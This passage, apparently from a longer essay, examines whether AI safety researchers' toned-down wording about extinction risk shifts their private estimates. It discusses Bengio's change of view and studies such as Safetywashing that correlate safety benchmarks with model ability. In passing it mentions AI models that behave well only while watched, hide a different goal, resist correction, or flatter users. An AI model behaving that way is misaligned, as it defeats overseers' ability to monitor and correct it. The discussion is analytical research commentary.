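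However, Echterhoff and colleagues also describe a study by Alexander Todorov in which some participants were explicitly told to write what suited the audience. Their memories still shifted, but their overall opinion of the person they described did not. An estimate of extinction risk is more like an overall opinion than a memory of a text, so a researcher who knows she is toning down her language may correct for it.

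### What daily work brings to mind

Hanna's estimate could also fall even if she never talks about the risk. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. If she spends every day working on blurred scans, small classifier failures will come to mind more easily than the catastrophe she read about as a student, so catastrophe may come to seem less likely to her.

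Yoshua Bengio describes something similar in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Before 2023, he writes, the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that "it was difficult to feel a threat". The systems really were incompetent, and he saw them every day. He doesn't blame his choice of words for the difficulty.

The researchers who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave AI Impacts higher estimates of the risk, and attention could be one reason. Hanna could test this on herself by spending an hour with the arguments that first convinced her. Her estimate should rise most of the way back if it dropped only because she stopped thinking about the danger, but rereading the arguments won't raise it if she has come to disagree with them.

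### When only the public statement moves

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification." His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) uses it to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. People who dislike a government may praise it for decades without coming to like it. Each of them watches how many others are willing to complain, and when enough do, the rest join in within weeks, so to an outsider the whole country seems to have changed its mind.

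Suppose ten researchers all privately think the chance of extinction from AI is 20%. One will say so publicly whatever the others do. Two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven are waiting for three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others. At first only one researcher speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. Then one of the two who were waiting for two others gets tenure and decides that one is enough. She speaks, which makes two, so the next person speaks, and so on until all ten have spoken. Nobody has changed their estimate of the risk, and only she has become more willing to speak.

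This can't describe machine learning as a whole, since NLP researchers guessed one another's views on catastrophe fairly accurately in 2022. It could still describe smaller groups, or people who hid how high their estimate of the risk was.

Scientists may also play down a risk in public for reasons other than social pressure. Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard's memory of 1939, when Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi believed the conservative thing was to play this down, while Szilard believed it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. By Szilard's account, Fermi's moderate language did not change his 10% estimate.

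Kuran thought that public silence could eventually change private belief. If nobody voices an opinion for long enough, younger people never hear the case for it, and a view that was once dangerous to express becomes one that hardly anyone considers. Because so many machine learning researchers are doctoral students, this could take less than a decade in their field. Newcomers would then lower the average estimate of the risk without Hanna coming to doubt anything.

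### An illustration of gradual drift

The following numerical model is only an illustration of how these accounts differ. No one has measured its main input, the speed of drift.

Suppose Hanna privately puts the risk at 20% but says 2% in public, and each year her private estimate closes a tenth of the gap between them. After *n* years her private estimate is 2 + 18 × 0.9ⁿ per cent, which is 18.2% after one year, about 12.6% after five and 8.3% after ten. No single year's change is large enough for her to notice. If she closed only a hundredth of the gap each year, she would still be at 19.1% after five years, a smaller change than an ordinary shift in mood would cause.

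Suppose the stigma vanishes after five years and Hanna starts to say exactly what she thinks. Her speech now matches her belief, so nothing in the model moves her back to 20%. She would stay at 12.6% unless something else changed her mind. Perhaps she returns to her old reading and old friends, and regains a tenth of the lost ground each year.

| | Drift: private | Drift: public | Falsification: private | Falsification: public |
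|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Year 5, before the stigma lifts | 12.6% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Year 5, after it lifts | 12.6% | 12.6% | 20% | 20% |
| Year 10 | 15.6% | 15.6% | 20% | 20% |

Under falsification, Hanna's public estimate jumps from 2% to 20% and stays there. Under drift, it jumps from 2% to 12.6%, then her belief recovers slowly and may never recover fully. Because her public estimate jumps in both cases, sudden candour doesn't rule out drift. To tell the two cases apart, an observer who had only her public statements would have to know what she believed at the start, or wait several years to see whether her estimate kept rising.

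Her confidential answers would distinguish drift from falsification much sooner, because her risk estimates would fall if her beliefs were drifting and stay level if she were only hiding them. The median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023 while public warnings multiplied. Falsification would produce roughly that result, but so would most researchers never having hidden their views and having no reason to change them.

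### How Yoshua Bengio changed his mind

In a candid and unusually detailed account from August 2023, Bengio says he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, on the danger of losing control of very capable AI. He understood the arguments intellectually but hadn't digested what they meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would enjoy large benefits long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for machines so unlike the existing ones. He was glad that some people studied the problem, but he carried on with his own work, "somehow looking the other way".

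When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 reasoned better still, apparently without any fundamentally new design. Bengio had also spent more than two years on a method that he thought might supply the deliberate reasoning such systems lacked, so his own work gave him reason to think the gap might close soon. He had expected human-level AI to take "decades to centuries" but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the open letter that called for more caution about systems beyond GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that no one yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

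Bengio says he believed the reassuring arguments, and he describes something like self-protection. He had built his identity on doing something good for humanity, and it was painful to think that the work might be destructive. He writes that people in that position tend to brush the thought aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments, which a researcher could do even in a field with no stigma. By his account, this wasn't preference falsification, because he doesn't say he had a frightening number in mind and kept it to himself. He also doesn't say that years of moderate talk had worn down an earlier fear.

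The evidence changed at the same time and could explain most of what happened. Suppose a researcher always thought that human-level AI, if it came, would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. In 2021 she gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, so she puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that arrives by then at 2%. After GPT-4 she raises the 10% to 80%, and her estimate of catastrophe rises eightfold to 16%. She is no more pessimistic about what such machines would do, and her colleagues' opinions of her did not influence the change. Bengio's largest stated change was also in how soon he expected human-level AI. Geoffrey Hinton also gave him a technical reason to think that machines that match human intelligence should soon exceed it, which is that digital systems can copy knowledge to one another far faster than people can talk.

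Still, timing doesn't explain everything. Bengio says he had never before thought to ask whether some knowledge was too dangerous to share, though a person can ask that even about a technology fifty years away.

Bengio's memory may also be unreliable. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, based on an interview later that August, describes a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, followed by a winter and much of a spring spent adjusting. In his own essay, he starts by looking for mistakes. Both could be true, but people who know how events turned out tend to remember early signs of the outcome. By then he was also telling the story to readers who shared his new worry, and in Higgins's experiments, people with that kind of audience came to remember things the way the audience saw them. David Krueger's recollection of how Bengio's position softened fits well with the essay, but it isn't fully independent, since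 Bengio thanks Krueger in the acknowledgements. Recordings of Bengio's talks from before 2023 would be a better check.

Bengio himself says that bias probably still affects his thinking. But he seems at least not to have believed what he wanted to believe, since he writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

Bengio's experience is weak evidence about a doctoral student's, because by 2023 he was famous and about as safe from reviewers' disapproval as anyone in the field. Researchers who become more worried also want to warn people, which gives them a reason to publish an essay about it. Someone whose estimate of the risk drifted from 20% to 8% over a decade of writing moderate papers would have no such reason, and might not notice the change.

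### Following the same researchers over time

To find researchers whose moderate language changes their private beliefs, someone would have to question them while the change was happening. A team could recruit several hundred machine learning researchers, many of them early in their doctorates, and survey them every year for at least five years, including those who leave academia. Each survey would ask in confidence for two estimates, the chance of human-level AI by a given date and the chance that it leads to extinction or permanent loss of control if it comes. New evidence about the speed of progress should mainly change the first. The survey would also ask what figure participants would give a journalist who was going to name them. If participants are hiding their beliefs, their public figures should move toward their confidential ones when the stigma weakens, but if they are persuading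 themselves, their confidential figures should move toward their public ones while the stigma lasts.

Readers who hadn't seen these answers would go through each participant's papers from that year and record whether the introduction names extinction, hints at it with a phrase like "tail risk", or mentions only everyday reliability. They would separately note any talk or article in which the participant argues that the danger is negligible, because the student essays suggest that arguing against a belief affects it more than not mentioning it.

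The order of events matters most. If Hanna's introductions become milder one year and her private estimate of the risk falls the next, writing more mildly may have changed her mind. If the estimate falls first, she is probably writing what she now thinks. The natural comparison is with people who started with about the same private estimate and kept speaking openly.

The team could recruit far fewer people if it measured the difference after five years instead of one. Suppose that changes in a person's answer vary by chance with a standard deviation of 8 points over either period. In the drift model, a guarded researcher is only 1.8 points below an open one after the first year, so the team would need about 310 people of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. After five years the difference is 7.4 points, and about 20 of each would be enough if drift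 is as fast as the model assumes and the team can keep participants from dropping out.

People who choose to be guarded may differ from others in ways that coding their papers can't capture. For example, they may have more sceptical colleagues who persuade them with good arguments. Asking participants every year which arguments or events had changed their minds would help, and would rely less on memory than an essay written afterwards. The team could also run a small experiment within the study. It would randomly assign participants to explain their research to a sceptical colleague they respect, a colleague who shares their worry, or someone who only wants to know about the code, and then ask for their estimates two weeks later. It should pay participants for their time but not for pleasing the reader, because people who were paid to do that in a 2008 study changed their messages without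 any matching change in their memories.

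## Does the rewording help or harm the work?

Moderate wording could change which research gets done, who does it and how far colleagues trust them, even if it never changed anyone's private beliefs. The case for rewording rests on three claims. The first is that methods that make present systems reliable will also help to control much more capable ones. The second is that more researchers will work on a problem if they can do so without embarrassment. The third is that researchers can test claims about present systems, which they mostly can't do for claims about superintelligence.

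The claim about methods matters most, because recruits are little use if they work on the wrong thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten researchers would study existential risk under its own name, while a hundred, including those ten, would study robustness. If a fifth of the robustness work also helps with existential risk, rewording raises the useful effort from ten people's work to twenty. If only a twentieth helps, the useful effort falls to five people's work.

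### Recruits and experiments

In 2016 many AI researchers preferred to discuss present systems. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recalled watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticing how often speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented *Concrete Problems* as a remedy for discussion that had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The rewording does make worries easier to test. After Langosco and colleagues turned a worry about wrong goals into a game with keys and boxes, anyone could test for the problem by counting the keys.

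It is harder to show that milder words brought in recruits. Safety papers multiplied after 2023, but by then ChatGPT had appeared and hundreds of researchers had openly signed a warning about extinction, so the growth may have other causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, report that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that messages about extinction have not led to sustained action. But people who join because of jobs may keep working on jobs rather than turn to extinction risk.

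*Reframing the AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, makes the bolder proposal of treating AI as software, with bugs and security holes. Most people would agree that it is madness to let a program that nobody has audited or can fix run critical infrastructure, and the same argument supports research on what happens inside neural networks. The post's author believed that a fair number of AI researchers privately accepted the risk but had too much to lose by acting on it publicly. They needed a description that was true, improved the standing of anyone who adopted it, and led people to act more safely. Once the software language had become respectable, advocates could move on to examples of AI systems that act like agents.

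To show how much wording matters, the author cited a well-known experiment on treatments for 600 patients. In it, 72% of participants chose a treatment when told it "saves 200 lives", but only 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die. The comparison is weaker than it looks because both descriptions of the treatment contain the same facts, whereas describing AI as buggy software leaves out the possibility that the system will resist correction.

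### Do present safety tests measure anything besides ability?

If methods for present systems carry over to future ones, we should learn something about the dangers of more capable AI from progress on present safety tests. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, with Dan Hendrycks as last author, checked whether these tests measure anything separate from general ability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That one number captured about 71% of the variation, so Ren and colleagues used it as each model's ability score. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

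ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for ability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

The ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. A "safety" test that correlates with them that strongly is hard to distinguish from another ability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

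| Test | What earns a good score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising confusing natural photographs | 0.98 |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
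| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

(ImageNet-A is for vision models, so Ren and colleagues used ordinary image-recognition accuracy as the measure of ability.)

"Safetywashing" concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests it examined were closely correlated with models' general ability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, watch its scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing. The criticism extended to Hendrycks's own work, since he had led the creation of ImageNet-A and ETHICS.

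The high correlations count against the claim that methods carry over. The argument about extinction assumes a very capable system, and a test that all capable models pass can't identify the dangerous ones. ImageNet-A is the worst case for the claim, because coping with odd pictures is close to what Hanna, the invented researcher who fears extinction, studies in her paper on hospital scanners. The claim seems stronger for jailbreaks, flattery and power-seeking, where more capable models did no better or did worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the work, advises researchers to focus on problems that larger models don't solve by themselves.

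Naming the real motive doesn't guarantee a better test, though. Researchers study scalable oversight because they worry about supervising superhuman AI, yet scores on two datasets they commonly use for it, QuALITY and GPQA, had correlations of 0.89 and 0.78 with models' ability. Ren and colleagues were as critical of alignment theory, which works back from a feared catastrophe to a research problem, as they were of ordinary patching of flaws. They called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research in machine learning, but thought it could still help people spot possible failures.

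A high correlation across models also doesn't prove that a safety method is useless. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. But on the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, the first gets 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the score also rewards accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration had one of 0.20. The Brier score could still show whether a new method had improved the calibration of a single model whose accuracy stayed the same.

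The lower correlations are imprecise too. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that one such correlation fell sharply when more models were included. The paper examined four safety tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether they are unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with a standard knowledge test, but among 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. The result also depends on how R-Judge is scored, since accuracy averaged over harmless and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with the same knowledge test. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's headline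 score.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check with 53 models and 56 tests of ability and safety. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on ability tests than with one another. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. In one bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" out of prejudice or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on this test correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias.

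Desai and colleagues also found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models quite differently. They caution that this doesn't necessarily make the tests bad, since a concept like bias may have several parts. But if two tests of "bias" can rank today's chatbots this differently, finding the word "robustness" in both a paper on scanners and an argument about superintelligence is poor evidence that the two problems have the same solution.

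### Which problems drop out?

The most serious objection to rewording is that it favours problems with a harmless present-day version, which the hardest problems may lack. The topics of published papers are consistent with this objection. Silva classified 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72%. Rewording is only one possible cause, since for most of that period no model was capable enough to scheme in an interesting way. Some work on deception may also be filed under interpretability, as in the 2026 classification.

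One reader of *Reframing the AI Risk* objected that calling AI "software" with "bugs" is "dangerously misleading". The wording implies that people know what they want AI to do and only need to program it more carefully, when in fact AI comes from a training process that nobody fully understands. The objection applies to research as well as publicity. Someone who thinks of AI as software with bugs will look for mistakes in a system that is trying to do its job, and will have no particular reason to check whether it is hiding a different goal.

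The same reader thought the proposal would make AI a small part of computer security, which is short of investment and has its own priorities. The plan to introduce the more alarming examples later has a similar weakness. By then the recruits would have careers, students and grants in software reliability, and could reasonably say they had never agreed to study anything else.

### Motives that readers don't know

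Suppose Hanna is worried about models that behave well only while someone is watching. She finds a method that raises a classifier's accuracy on a new hospital scanner from 80% to 90%, and her paper doesn't mention the worry. Reviewers can check the result and its value to hospitals. But they can't tell her that it has little bearing on her worry, since a classifier's failure on a new scanner involves no deception. Leaving out her motive protects Hanna from unfair reviewers, but it also keeps good reviewers from giving her this advice.

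Hanna's accuracy figures are equally good whatever her reason for measuring them. Leaving out the motive matters more in a research agenda or a grant application, where readers are deciding what to work on or fund. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction might choose different problems from a list if she knew its authors had compiled it with extinction in mind.

Colleagues who discover the motive for the rewording may also feel misled. A commenter on *Reframing the AI Risk* imagined machine learning researchers asking what a phrase like "advanced software security" meant and deciding that the "paranoid AGI transhumanists are getting sneaky and using euphemisms now". The commenter added that new terms could confuse people who were already sympathetic, and would become less useful because the stigma was already fading. Researchers have since become much more willing to discuss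 the risk in public, as the commenter expected.

The remark about euphemisms is a guess about how other people would react. Hendrycks's career is slight evidence against it. He published his existential reasons for many of the problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2022, and NeurIPS still accepted a paper he co-wrote with Ren and colleagues in 2024. But he had only said less in one paper than in the next, whereas a plan to win people's agreement first and tell them the rest later gives them a better reason to feel tricked. This plan was also on a public website where any of them could find it.

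### Objections from researchers on present harms

When researchers present their work as accident prevention, readers can fairly ask how well it explains real accidents. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe applied the vocabulary of *Concrete Problems* to several failures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. One was the death of a woman in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car hit her. In that vocabulary, the crash looks like a failure of safe exploration, since the company was collecting data on public roads and its software didn't identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. But federal investigators put the crash down to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The person at the wheel had been looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked on drivers' behaviour, though they could have.

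Two years earlier, a Tesla on autopilot had hit a truck after failing to distinguish its white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over, but had come to rely on the system and didn't react. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods give a machine no reason to avoid interruption, but their theorem doesn't help when the person in charge fails to interrupt.

Raji and Dobbe also objected to the assumption that designers mean well and are surprised by side effects. They cited a lawsuit accusing Netflix of exposing customers' private records in a competition to improve its recommendations. The company stood to gain from the practice that put its customers at risk. They also cited a Texas cancer centre that invested $62 million in an IBM system, which learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy laws kept it from patients' records. The system was often too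 general to help doctors and slow to adapt to a new kind of drug.

A fair defence of *Concrete Problems* is that it was for machine learning researchers, who can fix a learning rule but not a company's management. But this also means that its agenda covers only part of accident prevention. Dobbe (2025) repeated the complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, similarly concludes that the field overlooks decades of knowledge from safety engineering.

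One moral objection is that research on extinction gains respect by presenting itself as work on real victims. A paper that opens with misdiagnosed patients sounds serious and humane, even if its author chose the problem for another reason and will never speak to a hospital. Silva's figures suggest that papers openly about safety rarely do this. Only 11% of their abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and only 8.8% use the vocabulary of ethics. But Silva put ordinary reliability research in a separate class, so Hanna's paper on scanners, which opens with patients, would probably not be counted among the safety papers.

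Whether the borrowing wrongs anyone depends on what the patients get. If Hanna's method works in hospitals, they benefit whatever her motive. If she mentions them only in the first paragraph and tests the method on toy images, they have good reason to object.

### Have shared words brought the two camps together?

Safety and ethics researchers now both write about robustness, transparency and oversight, which might have led them to work together. Roytburg and Miller provide the best evidence on whether it has. They selected 6,442 papers from 102,329 published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 (9.5%) both.

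Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1% for links within the same camp comes from a network of 4,564 authors, each with at least two papers in the collection. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. The figure was 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so the connection between the camps depends on a few prolific people mostly because the whole network does.

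Safety and ethics researchers are much less divided in their vocabulary than in their co-authorship, so they can evidently learn one another's terms without writing papers together. About half of the authors in the network (51%) had used keywords from both lists somewhere in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety papers had become more similar to ethics papers over the years.

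Some of the 83.1% comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors were more likely to get the same label because they shared a paper's keywords. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. They also combined all six years in one network, so the result can't show whether the camps were moving together or apart. Shared words had not produced close collaboration by 2025, but without them the camps might have been further apart.

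### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A defender of rewording could also argue that milder language is considerate, because open talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in three experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines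 in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across topics. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones. The second experiment found a drop of 0.42 points, on a ten-point scale, in how much people thought immediate harms would matter. After correction for the number of hypotheses, that result was of borderline statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

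A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, took the result to mean that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Her caution is sensible, because the experiments measured concern, and people can worry about two things at once. A funder can't give the same $1 million to both a project on loss of control and one on discrimination. Conference chairs who accept about a quarter of submissions also have to choose, and a reviewer may have built a career on one of the two subjects. The participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, while funders and reviewers have heard the arguments for years.

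Researchers could test whether mentioning extinction draws money away from present harms by asking experienced grant reviewers to divide a fixed budget among ten proposals, several of them on present harms. One technical proposal would open with extinction for half the reviewers and with hospital scanners for the rest. If reviewers who read the extinction version gave less to the projects on present harms, the critics would be right about funding, even though Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on public concern. If they only gave less to the technical proposal, the critics would have little to fear from candour about extinction, but Hanna would have a good reason to keep writing about scanners.
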